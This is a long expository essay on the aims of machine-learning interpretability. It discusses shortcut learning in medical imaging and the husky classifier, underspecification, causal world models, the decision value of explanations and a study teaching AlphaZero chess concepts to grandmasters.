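The model estimated the probability that a patient with asthma dies, P(death | asthma), which is 5%. To allocate the places, the hospital needed the probability that such a patient would die if given ordinary care, P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), which is 20%. A model that predicted 20% for asthma patients would have been safer but would have scored worse on the test data.

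Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. In the first year under the new policy, the death rate among asthma patients is 20%. A model trained only on that year's records would give asthma patients their places back, and their death rate would return to 5%. The next model would then take the places away again.

### What the explanation can and cannot supply

To serve this aim, an explanation must help someone predict how the model will perform under the new conditions. A faithful explanation can show which features the model relies on, but the person also needs to learn from another source whether those features will still predict the outcome.

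Another hospital could have exactly the same records, but because asthma actually protects people there, so that asthma patients would die at a rate of 5% under any care. Training would produce the same model, and any method of explaining it would give the same result. Yet the model could safely allocate care only in this second hospital. A doctor could distinguish the two hospitals by knowing how each treats asthma, but no one could do so from the explanation, since it is identical in both.

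Testing the model in the new setting would still give better evidence than any explanation. But this requires cases from that setting with known answers, and a hospital cannot record the effects of a model's decisions until it tries them.

### Huskies and newsgroups

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known demonstration that explanations can reveal a transfer problem, although it presents the experiment as a test of trust. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

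The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that mattered most. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

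Almost half of the students had worked out the problem from the two mistakes before they saw any explanation. No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The study also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have made students suspicious of a good model as well.

A less famous experiment in the paper is better evidence about transfer. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. One used all the words, including authors' names and header text that happened to identify the group. For the other, the researchers first removed many of these words by hand. They then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject.

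| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher test score did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts, usually picked the one that did better on the web pages after comparing explanations for a few posts. In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this, each taking under four minutes, made it more accurate on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen. The explanations showed them which words the classifier used, and they already knew that words such as an author's name have nothing to do with theology.

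### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The researchers had deliberately put the snow in the training data, but models also learn such features from data that no one has manipulated. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of the others.

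A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when the two sources were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score can exceed both because AUC compares pairs of patients. In roughly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only the hospital scored 0.861.

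To check whether the networks exploited this, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but was 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the images included just 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

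A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Someone who covered the token after seeing the heatmaps would have removed the most visible clue but left most of the others.

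During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups created a more extreme version of the problem by training networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so that any difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, gathered largely from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Using simpler models did not help, and neither did counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

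Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often they highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then changed the images to test whether these features affected the predictions. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. A good way to use an explanation is to form a suspicion from it and then test that suspicion by changing the input.

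They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. If men tested positive more often than women in both places, a network could pass the test by relying on a patient's sex. Their networks could recognise sex in images from both sources, so the COVID-19 models could have used this shortcut, although this does not show that they did.

Researchers can train a model to ignore a known shortcut, or check whether a dataset contains it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It performed better at outside hospitals than a standard network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors trained on properties such as sharpness and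 contrast, which were then tested on whether they could separate positive from negative images. The sharpness and contrast detectors could do so in one popular COVID-19 dataset, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This check can miss any shortcut that nobody thought to train a detector for.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the asthma and X-ray cases, the shortcut improved the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because training on such data rewards the wrong rule. They also describe a failure in which training could produce a model that transfers well from the same data, but may just as easily produce one that doesn't. They call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many models with nearly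 the same test score.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, differing only in the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of training. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

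The same thing happened with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had similar calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

Underspecification limits what we can learn about transfer from the data and training method, since both were the same for every copy. Each trained model therefore has to be examined separately. Explaining an individual model might reveal how it differs from the others, but D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, such as scoring the model separately on each group of patients, scoring it on altered images, or changing one detail of an input and checking the output. These tests require access only to the model's predictions, though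 someone still has to decide which changes to test.

### Features that nobody suspected

An explanation would be most valuable if it revealed a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network learning to estimate bone age would use the tag. In other versions, the spurious feature was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They checked whether each model relied on the feature by adding it to new images. A model counted as spurious if this switched more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the class linked with the feature, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

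When an image contained the tag, saliency maps of the spurious model highlighted it. The maps were much less useful for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look. Maps of the normal model also tended to highlight the tag, which would be a false alarm.

The researchers then simulated a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. They scored how similar the maps of spurious and normal models were, with 1 meaning identical, and concluded that the maps would not alert the developer. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by the researchers' own guideline, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of spurious and normal models, with a different measure, and concludes more hopefully that some methods may detect unknown spurious features.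 However, a developer usually has only one model and no normal model to compare it with, and a difference that a statistic can detect may mean nothing to someone looking at a single map.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that it might rely on a spurious feature. The explanations were saliency maps from SmoothGrad, scores from TCAV for how much the model depends on concepts chosen by the user, or lists of the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

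| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only when given a warning, so these methods can't be relied on to catch an unsuspected fault. Still, unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubts, though not enough for people to reject the model.

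Newer methods try to find possible shortcuts as well as test for them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations for a class and have a person review them. In recordings where they had controlled which sounds occurred together, the method revealed that a model was using laughter to predict applause. The reviewer doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance or happen to open an example that reveals it, but still has to judge whether laughter will accompany applause where the model will be used.

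False alarms remain a problem when explanations are used to find shortcuts. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to emotional speech so that a model would rely on them. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. However, in the example the researchers present, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance. They think this was accurate, because a model trained on few coughs may well react to one. If so, both explanations were faithful, and a user would have to judge from the size of the score whether a cough was a shortcut or only a disturbance.

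*UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for text classifiers that uses examples in which a suspected clue points to the wrong label. For example, if the name of a famous director is common in positive film reviews, the test takes the negative reviews that mention the director and counts how often the model wrongly calls them positive. If the model makes this mistake on 30% of them but on only 10% of negative reviews without the name, it probably relies on the name or on something that tends to appear with it. The researchers then change the text to find out whether the clue itself is responsible. Because the screening test needs examples that go against the pattern, it could not have been used on the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues criticised, where the source matched the label in every case.

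Looking inside a network has not removed the difficulty. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple or training data is scarce or corrupted. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, where developers concerned about transfer need them most.

### How far transferability is a causal matter

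Transferability overlaps with causality, because the outside knowledge needed to judge transfer is often causal. The usual argument for connecting them is based on invariance. Each variable depends on its direct causes through some mechanism, and intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged. A model that predicts an outcome from all its direct causes should therefore keep working whatever else changes, as long as nobody interferes with the mechanism that produces the outcome. Researchers have used this idea to look for causes by collecting data in several environments and keeping the features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in all of them.

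In the invented hospital, asthma patients' risk of death rises from 5% to 20% after the hospital starts using the model, because their care changes. Their risk under each type of care stays the same. Including type of care in the model would not have been enough, because no asthma patient in the records received ordinary care, so the model could not have learned the 20% figure from them.

A feature can transfer without being a cause of the outcome. The shadows on an X-ray are effects of pneumonia, and a diagnostic model should use them, since the disease produces similar shadows everywhere. But the right prediction also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as frequent in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia where 34.2% of patients have the disease, as at Mount Sinai, and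 a 9% chance where 1% do, as in Indiana. A model calibrated in one place would therefore give badly wrong probabilities in the other, even though pneumonia produces the shadow in the same way in both.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction, from transfer to causal knowledge. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score, such as a model scored on whether its predictions are correct. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. They prove that if the regret is small under a sufficiently large set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. When regret is small, the reconstruction error grows in proportion to it, and there is no error if the agent always decides optimally.

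The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether an asthma patient will die, and that we tell it that an unrelated accident will kill a random share q of the patients. If p is the risk of dying from pneumonia, the total risk is q + (1 − q)p. The best prediction switches from "survives" to "dies" when this reaches one half, so the switch reveals p:

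p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If an agent switches at q = 0.375 when all the patients receive ordinary care, it is acting on a risk of 20%. If it switches at about q = 0.474 when they all receive intensive care, it is acting on a risk of 5%. We can therefore work out from its decisions that intensive care causes a 15-percentage-point reduction in risk, even if no one can find that effect in its weights.

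The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention on the environment's variables, including variables that it can't observe, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on any of the others.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This rules out the hospital that allocates care by predicted risk, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.
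- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, for example those in which a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

Richens and Everitt let the agent know which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because any knowledge an agent needs when it is told the shift, it also needs when it has to discover the shift itself. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under such shifts.

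The theorem shows that robustness to every such change requires causal knowledge. It doesn't show that a pneumonia model needs a causal model of medicine to work in another hospital, or that a pneumonia model that works there has one. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal structure. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a successor to *Robust agents learn causal world models*, suggests that different abilities to generalise require different degrees of causal knowledge.

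The theorem also does not give a hospital a way to check whether a model will transfer. Reconstructing the causal model requires the agent's decisions under all the shifts, and the reconstruction is reliable only if those decisions were good. A hospital that knew they were good would already know that the model transfers. The practical lesson is that two causal structures can produce identical training data but require different decisions after a shift, and in that case no training method can guarantee good decisions without further data or assumptions.

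### When a finding about a model has to transfer

People also ask whether an interpretability finding will hold on new inputs, which is different from whether the model will perform well on them. The wolf classifier fails on huskies in snow, but the finding that it relies on snow still holds there, which is why the finding is useful. Conversely, a language model may perform a task equally well on a new kind of prompt while using a different circuit from the one researchers identified.

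Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that findings often don't carry over. Tan and others (2024) found that a probe accurately detected a concept in a model's activations, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Miller and others (2024) found that removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the circuit was brittle under distribution shift.

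In Joshi and colleagues' main example, steering makes a language model refuse harmful requests more often. As with sentiment, the result covers only the tested prompts, so it may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

An average effect can mislead when the mix of requests changes. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points for plainly worded requests and has no effect on requests disguised as fiction. If 90% of the test prompts are plain, the average effect is 36 points. If only 10% of the harmful requests in real use are plain, the average effect there is 4 points. A researcher who measured the two types separately could calculate the second figure from the first experiment, assuming that the effect on each type stays the same. The theory of transportability, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, sets out when such calculations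 are valid. The calculation cannot include a type of request that nobody has tested, because the effect of steering on it is unknown.

Researchers can test a finding much as they would test a model, by holding back whole kinds of input rather than just a random share of the prompts. Some findings pass this test. For example, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted using rare words also worked for common words, even though their connections differed.

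## Informativeness: what an explanation adds to a decision or to knowledge

A model can be accurate in every hospital that uses it and still give doctors too little information to decide well. Lipton illustrates the problem with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to publish a paper. The adviser only names a conference. The advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with what she knows. Suppose she has just found a mistake in one of her experiments. If the adviser had mentioned that the conference's reviewers care most about strong experiments, she would know to look elsewhere.

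Informativeness, Lipton's fourth aim, means that an explanation helps a person decide better, or know more, than they would with the prediction alone. The explanation doesn't have to show how the model works. In Lipton's example, a diagnosis comes with similar past cases that support it. A doctor who looks these up may notice that all of those patients had an earlier operation that her own patient never had, and give the diagnosis less weight. The cases are useful to her even if a separate program found them and the model reached its diagnosis in some other way.

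### A gain that people can miss

In decision theory, the value of information is how much seeing a signal before deciding increases the expected payoff. Suppose doctors use an AI to answer a yes-or-no question about scans. Half of the scans come from an old scanner (group A) and half from a new one (group B). The AI is right 90% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. A doctor working alone is right 60% of the time in both groups, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

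A doctor who always follows the AI is right 70% of the time. If an explanation reveals which group a scan belongs to, for instance by highlighting a mark that only the new scanner prints, she can follow the AI in group A and her own judgement in group B. She is then right 75% of the time, so the information adds 5 percentage points to her accuracy. If she still follows the AI in both groups, her accuracy stays at 70%.

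She can also lose. Let r_A and r_B be the shares of scans in each group on which she uses her own judgement instead of the AI's answer. Then

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.05 r_B − 0.15 r_A

If the doctor overrides the AI on a third of the group A scans, she cancels the whole benefit of overriding it on every scan in group B. To avoid this, she has to know how accurate the AI is in each group. An explanation that reveals a scan's group does not help her if she has never seen those figures.

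### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the value of information to explanations in general. A researcher must first specify the decision by listing the possible states of the world s, the available actions a and the payoff u(a, s) for each combination. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. If she orders one, the payoff is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. If she doesn't, the payoff is ε, a number between 0 and 1. She should therefore order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

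Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often every signal occurs with every state. After seeing a signal V, this agent updates its beliefs correctly and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Its average payoff is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ]

Without any signal, the agent can only choose the action that is best on average, which gives R(∅). Now let X be all the available information about a case, Z the explanation, and H the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three values:

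- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that any agent could gain from the information in the case. The explanation alone could supply R(Z) − R(∅) of this.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), the part of the available information that people's own decisions do not already reflect. Here the explanation alone could supply R(H, Z) − R(H).
- The behavioural value is B − B₀, where B is the average payoff people actually achieve with the explanation and B₀ the average payoff they achieve without it.

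The theoretic value depends on the decision, not the explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before building anything. If it is close to zero, no explanation will help much. Estimating the human-complementary value requires a pilot study in which people decide without explanations. In the scanner example, a pilot might show that doctors already recognise images from the new scanner and ignore the AI's answers for them, so an explanation that reveals the group would add nothing. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with the explanation itself.

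Guo and colleagues calculated the first two values for the biopsy decision using real chest X-rays. They used blood tests that indicate heart trouble as a proxy for the disease and set ε to 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal agent achieves without any information. Similar past cases contained more usable information than LIME or SHAP explanations, which supports Lipton's choice of example. However, each kind of explanation contained far less than the X-rays.

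The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the decisions in the study contained almost no information about the blood tests. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a simple rule to written radiology reports rather than collecting them from doctors, so the apparent room for improvement may reflect the rule more than doctors' judgment.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

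An explanation computed from the input alone has no value to an ideal agent who sees that input. If the explanation Z is a function g(X) of the input X, then P(s | X, Z) = P(s | X) for any state s, so the agent has the same beliefs, best action and expected utility with or without the explanation.

Guo and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the explanation may also depend on the model's prediction. The result still holds if the explanation method makes random choices, as LIME does when it generates altered copies of the input, provided those choices are unrelated to the true state. The prediction itself has no value to an agent who has all the model's inputs, since the agent could work out the probabilities without it.

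People benefit from explanations because they are not ideal agents. Guo and colleagues describe two ways they fall short. Some people perceive the input imperfectly. A tired doctor may miss a faint shadow on an X-ray, and checking a highlighted area takes less effort than searching the whole image again. Others have accurate beliefs but don't always choose the best action, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether the AI's answer is right, so that they rely on it more when it probably is. They can make a rough check by comparing the features that LIME or SHAP marks as important with those they would have considered themselves, though this works only if their own idea of what matters is sound.

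Unlike the ideal agent in the proof, people also don't know the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. A doctor who has seen only three patients like the current one doesn't know how often such patients turn out to be ill, so learning what happened to similar past patients can give her new evidence. A heatmap can't, because it only rearranges information about the current patient.

Someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI has no basis for judging a highlight or a past case. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help that person only if it directly contains information about the true state, for example by giving the probability that the prediction is correct.

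### What people gained in practice

Guo and colleagues used their definitions to reanalyse two older experiments. In one, an AI helped people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The other was the experiment by Bansal and others on beer and book reviews, in which explanations did not improve team accuracy. Guo and colleagues also ran a new experiment that imitates an audit of a language model. The table shows how much accuracy changed when decision-makers received explanations.

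| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |
| Model audit | One or two internal features | 0 |
| Model audit | Three, four or five internal features | +2, +3 and +4 |

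For the hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The heatmap of important words and the similar reviews could each have supplied between about a quarter and two fifths of the rest. For the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues say that applying their method beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result. This is plausible, but two experiments with known outcomes are a weak test of a forecasting method.

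The random heatmap highlighted words regardless of their importance, yet it helped almost as much as the real heatmap, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (3 to 10 points for the random one, 7 to 13 for the real one). Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from something other than the choice of words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully, or made them accept more of the AI's answers, which helps if the AI is better at the task than they are. The calculated values measure how much information was available, but can't show whether people improved by using it.

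The calculated values are also less certain than the formulas suggest. Every review is unique, so an agent could memorise the right answer for each one and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into clusters and treat each cluster as a single signal. The calculation then leaves out any differences between cases in the same cluster, but someone who reads the original review could use those differences to beat the supposed maximum. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that experiments show people the clustered version, but participants in the two older experiments had read the original texts.

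For the audit, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The decision-maker saw a comment and a continuation written by one of the models, and had to decide whether that model's training data had been toxic. The explanations listed up to five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description. An ideal agent would have needed only three, which contained nearly all the usable information and left a gap of about 4% of the theoretic value. The decision-maker kept improving with the fourth and fifth features, so it had not made full use of the first three.

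The decision-maker in the experiment was Qwen3-14B, a language model that had also written the feature descriptions. No human auditors took part. The experiment shows that the features contained information relevant to the audit, but it is poor evidence that people would make better decisions with them.

The proof about the ideal agent also doesn't cover every audit. It assumes that the explanation depends only on the input and the prediction, but an auditor doesn't know which model she is dealing with. Two models can write the same continuation with different internal activations, so features taken from those activations can reveal something that even an ideal reader could not work out from the input and the continuation. That makes internal activations worth examining when the question is about the model itself.

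### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

An explanation may help a doctor read one scan without improving how she reads later ones. To find out whether people have gained lasting knowledge, researchers have to test them on new cases without the AI.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play better than any person by playing against itself, had discovered ideas that strong players could learn. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

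They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which the activations were consistently higher in the chosen line. Such a direction may represent something the good plan increases, such as control of space.

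Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. They trained that version on positions that exemplify the concept and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

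Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives their ratings as between 2600 and 2800. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they solved new positions for the same concepts without help. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to learn from examples alone.

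| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. In one study position, one player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the natural square. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen. The player had missed AlphaZero's idea in all four of the first positions for this concept but found it in two of the four new ones. Another player found AlphaZero's move in one position before studying a different concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new position afterwards.

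Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which can't be right if they calculated it in the usual way. Scores can only change by whole positions, so with this pattern of results the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain is more than twice that minimum, but the 13 results come from only four people and are not independent.

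A more serious weakness is the lack of a human control group. The players learned from sample positions, and the discovered concepts only determined how those positions were grouped. To show that the concepts mattered, some players would have had to study AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions, but not for people. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possible, though they argue that players at this level always look for such moves.

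The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. But a correct answer only meant agreeing with AlphaZero. The study didn't measure whether the players won more games afterwards or still remembered the ideas months later. Schut and colleagues fairly call it a proof of concept. It provides some evidence that people at the top of their field can learn from examples selected using a network's activations.

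### Explanation as a conversation

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest that a future study could let players try a move and see the reply. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, has since proposed a more ambitious approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). In this approach, a language model helps its user understand it through conversation. Over many turns, the model takes the initiative in explaining and keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, while the user forms a better idea of how the model behaves.

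Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor that finds out a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The tutor then introduces an unfamiliar concept through puzzles chosen to be slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and the player can ask questions along the way. Kim and colleagues also imagine researchers questioning a model while altering its internal activations, then comparing its account with the changes they made.

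Guo and colleagues value an explanation only for what it adds to a decision, whereas Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable models. They still want to test that understanding. A user who has learned what a model rates highly, such as flowery language, should be able to predict its ratings of new answers. Where nobody can check such predictions against the model, they suggest measuring results on a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

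Kim and colleagues report no experiment. They acknowledge that their approach needs a cooperative model, so they recommend other methods for detecting deception. They also acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare.

Testing users on new cases deals with some of these difficulties. A user who has learned a false account of the model's preferences will predict its ratings badly, however convincing the conversation was. The same test can also assess users who reached the same understanding in different ways. But someone who predicts the ratings well could still be wrong about what causes them. This hardly matters for the chess player, because a concept that helps win games is useful even if AlphaZero doesn't use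 it in quite that form.

### Whether "useful information" is too broad

Lipton suggests that one purpose of an interpretation may be to convey "useful information of any kind". One objection is that this excludes almost nothing, since an explanation that exposes a shortcut or suggests an experiment also conveys useful information. Nearly any explanation could count as successful, because someone might find a use for it.

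Naming the decision an explanation is meant to help with answers much of this objection, because the explanation can then fail to do so. In the beer experiment, the explanations highlighted words in each review but did not help people decide whether the review was positive, so they were not informative for that decision.

The choice of decision also matters, as an invented version of the biopsy example shows. Half of the patients have the disease. One explanation reveals a sign present in 40% of ill patients and no healthy ones. Another reveals a sign present in 40% of healthy patients and no ill ones. The table shows the ideal agent's average payoff for two values of ε, the payoff for not ordering a biopsy.

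| Information | Biopsy rarely worthwhile (ε = 0.8) | Biopsy usually worthwhile (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Sign that confirms the disease | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Sign that rules it out | 0.80 | 0.54 |

When ε is 0.8, the agent normally orders no biopsies, so only a sign that confirms the disease can change its action. When ε is 0.2, it normally orders one for everybody, so only a sign that rules out the disease can change its action. Which explanation is more informative therefore depends on ε. These two explanations have no fixed order, but some pairs do, because one is at least as good as the other for every possible decision. The statistician David Blackwell studied this relation in the 1950s, and Guo and colleagues use it for cases in which the payoffs are uncertain.

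Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want researchers across the field to state who will use a finding and what that person will do differently because of it. Researchers would then carry out the action and compare its results with those of simpler methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues count the chess study among the few that both propose a precise action and give strong evidence that it works.

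The demand is harder to meet when people explore without a decision in mind. Lipton mentions researchers who train a predictive model only as a convenient way to explore their data. A biologist who does this can't list her possible actions and their payoffs, since she doesn't yet know what she will find. Sometimes a test can replace the decision, as with the new chess positions, but this requires knowing what the person is supposed to learn.

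Orgad and colleagues accept that such exploratory work is necessary. Their example is a 2021 paper by Geva and others, which described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored content. The paper proposed no particular use for this idea, but other researchers later built on it to edit individual facts in a model. Nobody could have calculated the value of that information in 2021, because the decisions it would improve did not yet exist.

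## When two aims count as different

Two aims with different names may still overlap. For example, if informativeness covers useful information of any kind, it may include the other three aims. One way to test whether two aims are different is to look for a possible explanation that meets the success condition of the first but fails that of the second, and another that does the reverse. If only one of these cases is possible, one aim is part of the other.

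The result depends on how we state the success conditions. For this test they are:

- Trust: the user can foresee when the model will keep its contract, here a contract to be accurate on the kind of cases it already handles.
- Causality: the reader reaches a true conclusion about what causes what in the world, or a hypothesis worth testing.
- Transferability: someone can predict how the model will perform under stated new conditions.
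- Informativeness: a person makes a particular decision better, or knows more about a particular subject, than with the prediction alone.

| Aims compared | Serves the first but not the second | Serves the second but not the first |
|---|---|---|
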